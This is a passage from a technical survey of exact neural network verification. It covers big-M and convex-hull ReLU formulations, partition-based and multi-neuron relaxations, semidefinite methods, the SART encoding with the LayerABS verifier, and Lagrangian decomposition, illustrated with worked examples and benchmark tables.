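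Hardware is still an obstacle for methods based on linear programs, which mostly run on CPUs, while bound propagation runs on GPUs. *Fit-LRP* (2026) optimizes the final bound exactly on a CPU and uses existing methods for the intermediate neurons. It can beat GPU-based branch and bound on some of the hardest safety problems for physical systems. But it has no GPU support yet, and the paper describes combining CPUs and GPUs as vital for larger systems.

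Another approach is to change the network so that bounds that are quick to compute are good enough. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, penalizes wide interval bounds and unstable neurons during training, which cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude with competitive accuracy. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* finds that removing small weights also tightens the bounds, and that the effect builds up with depth. Neither method can be used when a network must be verified exactly as it is.

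## Tighter relaxations of ReLU neurons

The big-M relaxation's other weakness is that it depends on a neuron's inputs only through their weighted sum, and better pre-activation bounds do not fix this.

For example, a neuron with two inputs x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 might output a = ReLU(y), where y = x1 + x2 − 1. Interval arithmetic gives the exact bounds on the pre-activation y, which are −1 and 1. The slanted side of the triangle is then a ≤ (y + 1)/2 = (x1 + x2)/2. At the input (1, 0), the neuron outputs 0, but the relaxation allows a = 0.5.

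Some error is unavoidable because a convex relaxation must contain every average of true points. The neuron outputs 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so every convex relaxation must allow a = 0.5 at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5). The triangle also allows 0.5 at (1, 0), whose coordinates have the same sum. This error is avoidable because (1, 0) is a corner of the box and so is not an average of other inputs in it.

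The smallest convex set containing all the true points is the convex hull. For this neuron it consists of four inequalities:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ x1 + x2 − 1
- a ≤ x1
- a ≤ x2

The third inequality is valid because an active neuron outputs x1 − (1 − x2), which is at most x1, and the fourth is valid for the same reason with x1 and x2 swapped. At (x1, x2) = (1, 0), the fourth inequality forces a = 0. The hull has half the volume of the big-M relaxation.

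Inequalities of this kind also give the exact minimum for the two-neuron network from the first section, where f = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The hull of the first neuron includes a1 ≤ 1 + x2, and the hull of the second includes a2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding them gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2, so f ≥ 1, and the minimum is exactly 1. The big-M relaxation gave only f ≥ 0, so the solver had to branch.

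### The inequalities that big-M leaves out

Anderson and colleagues worked out the full list of inequalities for a neuron with n inputs. Let input i range from L_i to U_i with weight w_i, let b be the neuron's constant, and suppose for simplicity that all weights are positive. (For a negative weight, L_i and U_i trade places.) Then for every subset I of the inputs,

a ≤ Σ_{i in I} w_i(x_i − L_i(1 − z)) + (b + Σ_{i not in I} w_i U_i)z.

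When z = 1, the right-hand side is the neuron's weighted sum with every input outside I raised to its maximum, so it is at least y. When z = 0, it is a sum of terms that are never negative, so a = 0 satisfies it. The example neuron has four subsets:

| Inputs in I | Inequality | Part of big-M? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | a ≤ z | yes |
| x1 | a ≤ x1 | no |
| x2 | a ≤ x2 | no |
| x1 and x2 | a ≤ x1 + x2 − z | yes |

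Of the subset inequalities, big-M includes only those for the empty set and the full set. The inequalities for all subsets, together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ y, form an ideal formulation of the neuron, so z equals 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxation. A network built from ideal neurons need not be ideal as a whole, so the solver may still have to branch.

The list has 2^n inequalities, and none of them is redundant. A neuron with 256 inputs has more than 10^77, so a solver can't include them all. Instead, it can start from the big-M formulation and add an inequality as a cut only when the current solution violates it.

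Finding the most violated inequality takes only n comparisons. The right-hand side has one term per input: w_i(x_i − L_i(1 − z)) if the input is in I, and w_i U_i z if it isn't. Picking the smaller term for each input gives the smallest right-hand side over all 2^n subsets. At x = (1, 0) with z = 0.5, the first input contributes 1 if it is in I and 0.5 if it isn't, while the second contributes 0 if it is in I and 0.5 if it isn't, so I contains only the second input. The resulting inequality, a ≤ x2, removes the false point a = 0.5.

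An older formulation describes the same convex hull without a long list of inequalities by giving each neuron its own copy of all its inputs. Between two layers of 256 neurons, it uses about 65,800 continuous variables, compared with 256 for big-M.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) eliminates z and describes the hull using only x and a. A linear-time search again finds the most violated inequality. This form also suits bound propagation, which has no binary variables. *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (Carrasco and Muñoz, 2024) extends the idea from ReLUs to S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid.

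### How much the cuts helped

Anderson and colleagues tested the cuts on a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs. For each of 100 random images, they picked a random wrong digit and used Gurobi to maximize its score minus the correct digit's score, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. Gurobi ran on one thread with a 30-minute limit. They repeated the test on a second network of the same shape, trained with a penalty on the size of the weights.

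| Method | Standard training: time (s) | Remaining gap | Weight penalty: time (s) | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big-M with the new cuts | 174 | 0.5% | 9 | 0% |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 | 6.0% | 435 | 1.8% |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 | 125.6% | 1,646 | 21.5% |
| A copy of the inputs per neuron | 890 | 1.3% | 1,120 | 3.0% |

(The averages are shifted geometric means, and the gap is the distance between the solver's upper and lower bounds when it stopped.)

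On the first network, the new cuts made Gurobi about seven times faster. Its default big-M run failed to finish 79 of the 100 problems. On the second network, the cuts made Gurobi 47 times faster, and it solved every problem in under two minutes. The penalty had raised the share of stable neurons from 28% to 73% and the classifier's accuracy from 97.2% to 98.0%.

This network suits the cuts unusually well. Of its 692 ReLUs, 676 are in the first layer, and each of those takes a patch of only 16 pixels as input. The formulation assumes that a neuron's inputs vary independently within a box, which is true of the pixels here. The inputs to deeper neurons depend on each other, so the cuts tighten the relaxation less there, though they are still valid.

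### Splitting the inputs into groups

*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) introduces formulations that lie between big-M and the full convex hull. It splits each neuron's inputs into N groups and treats the weighted sum of each group as a single input.

Let s_k be the weighted sum of group k, with bounds p_k ≤ s_k ≤ q_k. Each group gets one new continuous variable v_k, and the neuron becomes

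- a = Σ v_k + bz, with a ≥ 0
- Σ (s_k − v_k) + b(1 − z) ≤ 0
- p_k z ≤ v_k ≤ q_k z for each group
- p_k(1 − z) ≤ s_k − v_k ≤ q_k(1 − z) for each group.

When z = 1, the last line forces v_k = s_k, so a = y. When z = 0, the third line forces v_k = 0, so a = 0, and the second line then requires y ≤ 0.

This formulation implies the inequalities from the full list in which each group is either entirely inside I or entirely outside it. There are 2^N of those. With one group, only the empty set and the full set remain, which is big-M. With one group per input, nothing is missing and the relaxation is the hull. For a neuron with 256 inputs in a layer of 256 neurons:

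| Groups N | New variables per neuron | New variables in the layer | Hull inequalities implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (big-M) | 1 | 256 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 512 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 256 (hull) | 256 | 65,536 | 2^256 |

To form the groups, Tsay and colleagues sort the inputs by weight and cut the list into equal parts, so that each group holds similar weights. Random groups did worse, and with bounds from optimization-based tightening, badly chosen groups did worse than plain big-M. The same tightening can also bound each group's sum. These bounds reflect how the inputs in a group depend on each other, which the hull over a box ignores, but computing them requires solving 2N + 2 linear programs per neuron.

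They ran Gurobi on a desktop computer with an hour per problem. The verification tests used two convolutional networks for digits, with 1,852 and 3,604 nodes, and two for CIFAR-10 color photographs, with 2,476 and 4,852. All formulations used bounds from optimization-based tightening. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100 in four of the eight tests, followed by the total.

| Network | Allowed change per pixel | Big-M | 2 groups | 4 groups |
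| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, smaller | 0.075 | 30 | 52 | 42 |
| Digits, larger | 0.075 | 21 | 36 | 31 |
| Photographs, smaller | 0.010 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs, larger | 0.010 | 40 | 72 | 35 |
| All eight tests | | 451 | 552 | 470 |

The formulation with two groups solved about 22% more problems than big-M and was several times faster on the problems that every formulation solved. The formulation with four groups has a tighter relaxation but solved fewer problems than the one with two, and fewer than big-M on the larger photograph network.

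In another set of tests, Gurobi had to find the worst perturbation exactly instead of stopping once it had determined the sign of the margin. These problems are harder, so the networks were mostly smaller. On a digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons, big-M solved 38 of 100 problems, the two-group formulation solved 59, and the four-group formulation solved 48. On a photograph classifier with the same hidden layers, big-M solved 62 problems, the two-group formulation 69, and the four-group formulation 85.

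### The limit of the triangle

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) precisely describes the limit shared by α-CROWN and OBBT with linear programs. The limit is narrower than the name verification papers often give it, the single-neuron barrier, suggests.

The limit applies to methods that keep the linear steps between layers exact and replace each constraint a = ReLU(y) with a convex set in terms of y and a. For given bounds l and u, the tightest such set is the triangle, so no method of this kind can prove a tighter bound than a linear program over the triangles. Salman and colleagues also proved that the limit holds for methods that keep the ReLUs exact and use Lagrange multipliers to penalize violations of the equations between layers. Even with the best multipliers, the bound equals the one from the triangles.

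To find out how much the limit matters, they solved the linear programs exactly for a range of digit and photograph classifiers, using more than 22 CPU-years. The smallest perturbation at which an attack succeeded was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest one the relaxation could prove safe. Solving the linear programs exactly improved only slightly on a much faster approximate method, so most of the gap did not come from solving the relaxation approximately.

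Salman and colleagues explicitly exclude the formulation of Anderson and colleagues from their result because its inequalities involve the individual inputs. They also exclude semidefinite relaxations. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues then showed that a fast method can go past the limit. Their bound-propagation algorithm uses the hull inequalities and verified more images than the exact linear program over the triangles, even though it still relaxes one neuron at a time.

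Even the hulls of individual neurons can give a loose bound when combined, as the two-neuron network also shows. Suppose we want to prove that a1 + a2 − x1 never exceeds 1.5. Its true maximum is 1. Adding the two triangle inequalities gives a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2, so the triangle bound is 2. The two hulls give the same bound. At x1 = x2 = 0, they allow a1 = 1, as the average of the first neuron's outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a2 = 1, as the average of the second neuron's outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The bound is loose because these averages use different inputs, and no single average produces both outputs.

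### Relations between neurons

The inequality a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1 closes this gap. It holds because a1 + a2 − x1 equals x1, x2, −x2 or −x1 in the four on/off patterns, and none of these exceeds 1. The inequality involves both neurons, so no relaxation that treats them separately can contain it.

A network has too many groups of neurons to use joint inequalities for every group. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* therefore picks only two or three neurons from a single layer at a time. Branch-and-bound solvers decide which neurons to split with heuristics that find those whose relaxation loosens the output bound most. The method adapts one of these heuristics to choose neurons for joint inequalities.

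The method forms sums over the chosen neurons with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, such as (a1 − y1/2) + (a2 − y2/2), which equals a1 + a2 − x1 in the example. Two neurons give 4 combinations of coefficients and three give 20. The method bounds each sum separately in every on/off pattern of the chosen neurons and keeps the weakest bound, which holds in all the patterns. This amounts to a small branch and bound that adds its result to the relaxation as one inequality.

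The experiments used digit classifiers and ran on dual-core machines with a limit of nearly four hours per query. The baseline was Marabou with DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method similar to CROWN.

| Network | Queries | DeepPoly only | Joint inequalities for selected neurons | Joint inequalities for nearly all neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
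| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| Mixed ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

(A leaky ReLU passes on a small fraction of negative values instead of zero.)

Generating inequalities for a few selected neurons raised the number of solved queries from 174 to 245, but 65 of the 71 additional queries came from a single network. Generating them for nearly all neurons took so long that most queries timed out. However, on one network with multiplications and a softmax, this approach solved all 36 queries, compared with 29 for the selected neurons and 10 for DeepPoly. Those 36 queries took an average of 1.8 hours each. The largest leaky ReLU network had only 800 neurons, and the comparison did not include α,β-CROWN or other GPU-based verifiers.

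Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that multi-neuron relaxations are also incomplete, however large the groups of neurons their inequalities cover. They can become complete if the verifier adds a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU neurons to the network, or if it divides the input range into convex pieces, which is a form of branching.

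### Products of neurons

Semidefinite relaxations instead link neurons through products of their variables. A ReLU with input y and output a satisfies a ≥ 0, a − y ≥ 0 and a(a − y) = 0, where the last condition holds because the output is either zero or y. These three conditions describe the ReLU exactly without a binary variable, but the last one contains a product. A semidefinite relaxation introduces a new variable for every product of two variables and arranges these new variables in a matrix M, which makes the condition linear in the entries of M.

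At a true point, M is the product of a vector and its own transpose. The relaxation only requires M to be positive semidefinite, meaning that tᵀMt ≥ 0 for every vector t. The doubly non-negative relaxation also requires every entry of M to be non-negative. This is valid because it represents each neuron by a and a − y, which are never negative, so their products are never negative either. Requiring M to be completely positive, which is stricter still, makes the formulation exact but NP-hard to solve.

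M also grows with the square of the number of neurons, because it has an entry for every pair. A network with 1,000 neurons has about two million distinct products. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) writes M as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, so the number of variables grows linearly with the number of neurons.

However, the problem is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum. Its value can lie above the true minimum of the relaxation, which makes it useless as a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for a certificate that the solution is a global minimum. The non-negativity conditions make this harder than for ordinary semidefinite relaxations, because one solution has many candidate certificates and only some of them may work. Their search solves a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the complete procedure does not yet scale.

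The bounds are very tight. On 100 random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 10 neurons, the method matched the exact mixed-integer answer 95% of the time. On wider and deeper random networks, the relaxation was exact in all but two instances, although the two-column solver found the relaxation's minimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape. The standard semidefinite relaxation became looser as the networks grew.

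All of these networks are tiny and have random weights. In a separate speed test, the usual interior-point solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on larger, trained networks.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) gives up some of this generality for speed. It brings the tightness of semidefinite relaxations to bound propagation for perturbations of limited Euclidean length, whereas most of the tests above limit the change to each pixel separately. It handles networks with up to 2.47 million parameters.

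### The cost per node

The running time of branch and bound is roughly the number of nodes times the time per node. A relaxation that makes each node five times slower has to shrink the tree by more than a factor of five to save time. For k copies of the two-neuron network side by side, the hull shrinks the tree from at least 3^k leaves to one. That would justify almost any slowdown per node, but the tree rarely shrinks that much for trained networks.

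The results of Tsay and colleagues for different numbers of groups show where the balance tips. On the digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons, the number of problems solved within an hour was:

| Groups per neuron | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved out of 100 | 38 | 59 | 45 | 31 | 22 |

With 10 or more groups, the tighter relaxation solved fewer problems than big-M. The best number of groups also depends on how hard the problem is. On the photograph classifier of the same shape, two groups were fastest on easy problems. More groups did better on harder problems, where the search tree is larger and a tighter relaxation can eliminate more nodes. Performance declined again from about seven groups.

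Writing out the inequalities is even worse. With five groups, the version with extra variables solved 45 problems, while the equivalent version with 2^5 inequalities per neuron solved 7.

Tsay and colleagues found that adding cuts at nodes during the search helped at some frequencies and hurt at others. They also tried adding a single round of cuts before the search began, with at most one cut per neuron. This raised the number of problems that big-M solved on the digit classifier above from 38 to 51, but lowered the total over the eight verification tests from 451 to 405.

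The last result differs greatly from the sevenfold speedup Anderson and colleagues measured. Their solver could add cuts repeatedly, and nearly all of their neurons took input from a few independent pixels. The verification tests also started from optimization-based bounds, which had probably already removed some of the error that the cuts would have fixed.

A cut is most likely to save more time than it takes when it is added near the top of the tree, because all the nodes below inherit it. Tsay and colleagues cite one verifier that added cuts at fewer than 0.025% of its nodes and another method that added them only at the root. In partial multi-neuron relaxation, Marabou likewise computes the joint inequalities once, before it splits any neuron, and uses the faster DeepPoly bounds for the rest of the search.

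## Encoding neurons with fewer binary variables

Tighter bounds remove binary variables by proving that neurons are stable. Some unstable neurons don't need a binary variable either, because relaxing them leaves the optimum unchanged. The encoding in *SART* (Sign-Absolute Reformulation Theory; Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) uses the signs of the network's weights to determine which neurons need a binary variable.

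### Signs and absolute values

SART starts from another way of writing the ReLU:

ReLU(y) = (y + |y|)/2

The right-hand side is y when y is positive and 0 when y is negative. Its only nonlinear term is |y|, and the sign of that term's coefficient in the objective determines whether |y| needs a binary variable.

A linear program can represent |y| by setting y = v − u, with u and v both at least 0, and using u + v in place of |y|. The sum equals |y| only when u or v is zero. For y = 2, the choice v = 2, u = 0 gives the correct value, 2, but v = 5, u = 3 also satisfies the constraints and gives 8.

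In a minimization where |y| has a positive coefficient, increasing u + v worsens the objective, so u or v is zero at the optimum and the linear program is exact. If the coefficient is negative, minimizing the objective increases u + v as far as the other constraints allow, so a binary variable is needed to force u or v to zero.

The big-M encoding has the same property. Its binary variable z appears only in the two constraints that stop the output a from being too high. These constraints are unnecessary in a minimization if raising a can only raise the objective.

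In the two-neuron network from the first section, y1 + y2 = 2·x1, so

f = 3 − x1 − |y1|/2 − |y2|/2.

Both absolute values have negative coefficients, so minimizing f takes two binary variables. Without them, the triangle relaxation gives a minimum of 0 instead of the true minimum of 1. Maximizing f is the same as minimizing −f, which makes both coefficients positive, so a linear program without binary variables finds the true maximum of 3, for example at x1 = −1, x2 = 0, where both neurons are off.

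### Halving the last layer

Optimization-based tightening solves two problems for each target neuron, one minimizing its value and one maximizing it. An unstable neuron in the preceding layer contributes to the target through a single weight. If that weight is positive, the unstable neuron needs a binary variable only in the maximization, and if it is negative, only in the minimization. SART therefore uses one binary variable for each such neuron across the two problems, while the standard encoding uses two.

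The saving is exactly half only when the two problems are counted together. Proving a property requires only the minimization, where the saving is the share of the last hidden layer's unstable neurons that have a positive weight. That share is zero for the two-neuron network. A classifier's margin is the difference between two scores, so in practice about half of its weights are probably positive.

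Neurons in earlier layers feed many neurons in the next layer, so their absolute values appear in constraints instead of the objective. Xu and colleagues conclude that each absolute value needs its own binary variable, whatever the sign of its coefficient. They also state as a theorem that SART uses the fewest binary variables possible, and that removing more would either make the verifier incomplete or contradict P ≠ NP.

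This cannot hold for every network. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026), in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*, study networks whose weights after the first layer are never negative. They prove that minimizing the output of such a network is a linear program, with no binary variables. If the relaxation sets one neuron's output too high, this cannot lower the outputs of later neurons or of the network, so the error cannot lower the minimum.

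This argument fails if even one weight is negative. As *Taming Nonconvexity with Epigraph Lifting* (2026) points out, raising a neuron's output can then lower the network's output, so the relaxed values may be arbitrarily far from the real ones. Most classifiers have negative weights, because a margin subtracts one score from another.

The same reasoning applies to individual neurons in ordinary networks. If every path from a neuron to the output has an even number of negative weights, increasing the neuron's value can never decrease the output, so a minimization doesn't need a binary variable for that neuron, whichever layer it is in. In a small example from Liao and colleagues with one neuron in each of two layers, a binary variable for the earlier neuron did not improve the bound when the product of the two weights had the favorable sign.

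In a dense network, however, almost no early neuron qualifies. If the last hidden layer has 100 neurons and the signs are random, a neuron one layer earlier has about a 1 in 2^100 chance of qualifying. A neuron in the last hidden layer has only one path to the output, so SART's saving appears there.

Splitting neurons doesn't eliminate the need for binary variables. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) shows how to rewrite any network so that each hidden neuron either only raises or only lowers the output, which at most doubles the network's size. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) used a similar split. But a neuron that both raises and lowers the output becomes two copies, and the copy that lowers it still needs a binary variable when the output is minimized.

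The claim about earlier layers is therefore close to true for dense networks with mixed signs, although P ≠ NP is too weak to prove it. A fast translation that always left just a few binary variables would contradict P ≠ NP, because a verifier could then try every case quickly. But a translation that reduced n binary variables to √n would still leave up to 2^√n cases, which grows faster than any polynomial in n, so P ≠ NP doesn't rule it out.

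### LayerABS

Halving the number of binary variables in only the last of five equally large hidden layers removes about a tenth of the total. Xu and colleagues apply SART to more layers with LayerABS, a verifier that treats each layer in turn as the last one. When LayerABS bounds a neuron in layer 4, the subproblem ends there, so layer 3 is its last hidden layer and SART applies to it. OBBT and MIPVerify also work forward through the layers, so only the encoding inside each subproblem is new.

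LayerABS proceeds as follows:

1. DeepPoly bounds every neuron using linear functions and no binary variables. If this proves the property, the search ends.
2. Otherwise, LayerABS works forward with a window that normally covers two layers of ReLUs. It encodes those two layers exactly and keeps DeepPoly's linear constraints for all earlier ones.
3. It minimizes and maximizes each neuron just after the window. In the window's last layer, SART gives a neuron a binary variable in only one of the two problems.
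4. The new bounds carry over to later windows, which then have fewer unstable neurons.
5. If the property is still unproven when the window reaches the output, LayerABS encodes the whole network exactly, with SART on the last hidden layer, and runs until it finds a proof or a counterexample or reaches the time limit.

The window in LayerABS resembles the rolling horizon of Zhao and colleagues. Their method keeps only the bounds on the neurons where the window starts, while LayerABS also keeps linear constraints that connect the window to the network's input.

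Both the window and SART reduce the number of binary variables, but by different amounts. Suppose every layer has n unstable neurons. The average number of binary variables in a subproblem is then:

| Layer of the target neuron | All layers, standard | All layers, SART | Window, standard | Window, SART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | n | 0.5n | n | 0.5n |
| 3 | 2n | 1.5n | 2n | 1.5n |
| 4 | 3n | 2.5n | 2n | 1.5n |
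| 6 | 5n | 4.5n | 2n | 1.5n |

For a neuron in layer 6, the window removes 3n binary variables and SART removes another 0.5n.

### Balanced signs

Xu and colleagues also ask which mix of signs makes a layer easiest to verify. Let p and q be the numbers of positive and negative weights that belong to unstable neurons. With SART, the maximization has up to 2^p cases and the minimization up to 2^q, so the worst-case amount of computation grows as 2^p + 2^q. For a fixed total p + q, that amount is smallest when p and q are equal or differ by one. With 20 weights, an even split gives 2,048 cases, a split of 15 and 5 gives 32,800, and 20 weights of the same sign give more than a million.

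They offer this as guidance for designing networks that are easier to verify, but say they have no empirical evidence that balanced networks are easier. The formula also assumes that the solver tries every case, which branch and bound rarely does.

The advice also assumes that both bounds are needed. Only the minimum matters for the final margin, and the 2^q term for the minimum is smallest when no weight is negative, which is the most unbalanced case. The networks that Liu and colleagues study are an extreme case of this.

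### What the encoding saves by itself

Xu and colleagues measured SART separately from LayerABS by using it to encode whole networks exactly and comparing it with a standard big-M encoding. They ran Gurobi 11 on a 16-core desktop processor and tested 100 correctly classified images per network, with a limit of 2,000 seconds each. In the table, "5×50" means five layers of 50 neurons, and ε is the largest change allowed to each normalized input value.

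| Network | ε | Solved, standard | Solved, SART | Time saved, all images | Time saved, without timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits 5×50 | 0.018 | 81 | 83 | 8.4% | 21.7% |
| Digits 5×80 | 0.019 | 76 | 78 | 4.3% | 10.4% |
| Digits 6×100 | 0.019 | 62 | 64 | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Digits 9×100 | 0.018 | 52 | 55 | 4.2% | 14.1% |
| Digits 10×80 | 0.015 | 73 | 74 | 11.0% | 29.8% |
| Digits 9×200 | 0.018 | 21 | 22 | 1.8% | 13.0% |
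| VNN-COMP digits 5×100 | 0.019 | 57 | 61 | 6.2% | 22.2% |
| VNN-COMP digits 8×100 | 0.018 | 40 | 46 | 6.8% | 29.1% |
| Photographs 5×50 | 0.010 | 83 | 85 | 18.4% | 31.0% |
| Photographs 6×80 | 0.004 | 84 | 87 | 23.5% | 34.4% |

The headline figure of "up to 34.4%" comes from the last row and excludes images that timed out. Counting each timeout as 2,000 seconds lowers the time reduction on that network to 23.5%. This second measure understates the gain, because a problem that would have taken 10,000 seconds counts the same as one that would have taken 2,100. When Xu and colleagues raised the limit to 20,000 seconds for seven hard problems on the VNN-COMP 5×100 network, SART took between 21% and 61% less time. At the original limit, however, SART solved only 26 more problems out of 1,000.

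Removing so many binary variables saves so little because the ones SART removes belong to neurons whose relaxation was already exact at the optimum, so branching on them would barely have helped. Gurobi doesn't identify these neurons in advance and may waste some time on them. Specialized verifiers mostly avoid this problem already. Liao and colleagues show that two scores these verifiers use to choose which neuron to split are zero for such neurons. SART would therefore probably add less to a specialized verifier than to Gurobi.

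The standard encoding was also a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues write both encodings with one constant per neuron, the larger of −l and u. That choice slowed MIPVerify the most in tests by Tjeng and colleagues. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, MIPVerify solved more problems than SART alone on four of the six digit classifiers that both verified. On the 9×200 network, MIPVerify solved 53 problems and SART solved 22.

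### LayerABS against other verifiers

Xu and colleagues then compared LayerABS with MIPVerify, Marabou and β-CROWN (the branch-and-bound method behind α,β-CROWN) on the six digit classifiers, using the same ε and time limit. Each cell gives the number of timeouts out of 100 and the average time in seconds, counting each timeout as 2,000 seconds.

| Network | LayerABS | MIPVerify | Marabou | β-CROWN on a GPU |
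| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5×50 | 13 (396) | 20 (600) | 48 (1,004) | 53 (1,047) |
| 5×80 | 17 (449) | 30 (807) | 54 (1,159) | 51 (1,046) |
| 6×100 | 17 (440) | 34 (925) | 58 (1,214) | 49 (990) |
| 9×100 | 16 (459) | 33 (964) | 69 (1,385) | 55 (1,111) |
| 10×80 | 10 (282) | 23 (675) | 55 (1,103) | 42 (845) |
| 9×200 | 25 (777) | 47 (1,199) | 60 (1,203) | 41 (830) |

LayerABS had the fewest timeouts on every network. It cut the timeout rate by up to 22 percentage points compared with MIPVerify, 53 with Marabou and 40 with β-CROWN, and the average time by up to 58.3%, 74.5% and 66.7%, respectively. On the largest network, LayerABS was only about 6% faster than β-CROWN, but it still had 16 fewer timeouts.

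Very little of this comes from SART. Xu and colleagues also ran LayerABS with the standard encoding, which separates SART's effect from that of the rest of the method. Over all 600 problems, MIPVerify timed out on 187, LayerABS with the standard encoding on 105, and LayerABS with SART on 98. SART accounts for about 7% of the total time saved relative to MIPVerify, and for between 3% and 14% on individual networks. Adding SART first, to the standard encoding of the whole network, gives a similar share of about 9%. The rest of the saving comes from DeepPoly and the layer-by-layer windows.

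Most of the proofs also come from the windows. On the 6×100 network, DeepPoly proved 32 images safe and the windows proved another 49. The exact encoding of the whole network settled two more. On the three deepest networks, it settled four of 300 problems.

LayerABS might do better with a time limit on each subproblem. Xu and colleagues set no limit in the complete verifier, to preserve completeness, but they set a 30-second limit in an incomplete version that skips the final exact encoding and uses a three-layer window. On the 9×200 network, the incomplete version proved 86 images safe in an average of 603 seconds, while the complete one proved 75 in 777 seconds. The wider window may explain part of the difference. A verifier with time-limited subproblems would still be complete if it kept the final exact encoding, which can decide any case the looser bounds leave unresolved.

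The incomplete version also proved one to seven more images safe per network than PRIMA, a 2022 verifier that uses joint inequalities for groups of neurons, and took 32% to 45% less time.

The complete verifiers in the comparison are mostly older designs, including MIPVerify from 2017 and β-CROWN from 2021. β-CROWN's results also look weaker than they should. It reported no counterexamples, although LayerABS found 19, which suggests that β-CROWN ran without the gradient attack that specialized verifiers usually try first. Its high timeout rate is still believable, because α,β-CROWN also left half of the images undecided on the 500-ReLU digit classifier that Liao and colleagues tested.

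However, two methods that combine α,β-CROWN with integer programs did far better on that classifier, and Xu and colleagues tested neither. Both left 13% of images undecided, but the refined version of α,β-CROWN took an average of 92 seconds and the method of Liao and colleagues took 46. Liao and colleagues' method was also tested on a photograph classifier with 16,634 ReLUs, where it left 11% undecided. The largest network in the LayerABS tests has 1,800 ReLUs.

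## Splitting the relaxation into one problem per layer

The methods so far change the program given to the solver by tightening its bounds, adding inequalities or removing binary variables. Branch and bound still has to solve a relaxation at every node of its tree, and a general linear programming solver does this slowly when the network is large. Lagrangian decomposition replaces that solver with a method that splits the same relaxation into one problem per layer, each simple enough to solve with a formula.

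Guignard and Kim described the general technique in 1987. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) applied it to the triangle relaxation. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) used it to build a complete verifier.

### Two copies of each pre-activation

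Neighboring layers share variables, because a neuron's pre-activation y is the result of one layer's weighted sum and the input to the next ReLU. Decomposition gives each side its own copy. The weighted sum produces y_A, and y_B goes into the relaxed ReLU. Requiring y_A = y_B for every neuron would give back the original linear program. Decomposition drops this requirement and adds a term λ(y_A − y_B) to the objective for each neuron. The number λ, called a multiplier, acts as a price on disagreement between the copies. For a given set of multipliers, the bound is

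q(λ) = min [ f + Σ λ_j(y_A,j − y_B,j) ],

where the sum runs over all hidden neurons and the copies may differ.

Any multipliers λ give a valid lower bound q(λ). When the real network processes an input, the two copies are equal, so the added terms are zero and the objective equals f. Since q(λ) is the minimum over all these points and many others, it cannot be higher than the true minimum of f.

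The layers no longer share any variables, so the solver can minimize over each one separately:

- For the input layer, it minimizes a weighted sum of the inputs over the box. An input with a positive coefficient goes to its lowest value, and one with a negative coefficient goes to its highest.
- For each unstable ReLU, it minimizes c·a − λy_B over the triangle, where c depends on the next layer's weights and multipliers. A linear function on a triangle always has its minimum at a corner, so the solver compares the values at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). For a stable neuron, the triangle shrinks to a line segment with two ends to compare.

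Computing c for a whole layer is the same operation as passing gradients backward during training, and computing y_A is an ordinary forward pass. So the solver can run on a GPU with standard deep learning software, which has fast routines for convolutional layers.

### The two-neuron network again

In the two-neuron network, y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2 and f = 3 − ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y2), and both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2. Suppose both neurons have the same multiplier λ. The input layer's problem is to minimize λ(x1 + x2) + λ(x1 − x2) = 2λ·x1, and its minimum is −2|λ|. Each ReLU's problem is to minimize −a − λy, which is 2λ at the corner (y, a) = (−2, 0), zero at (0, 0) and −2 − 2λ at (2, 2). The bound is 3 plus the minima of these three problems.

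| Multiplier λ | Input layer | Values at a ReLU's three corners | Minimum per ReLU | Bound on f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, −2 | −2 | −1 |
| −1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2, 0, −3/2 | −3/2 | −1/2 |
| −1/2 | −1 | −1, 0, −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | −2, 0, 0 | −2 | −3 |

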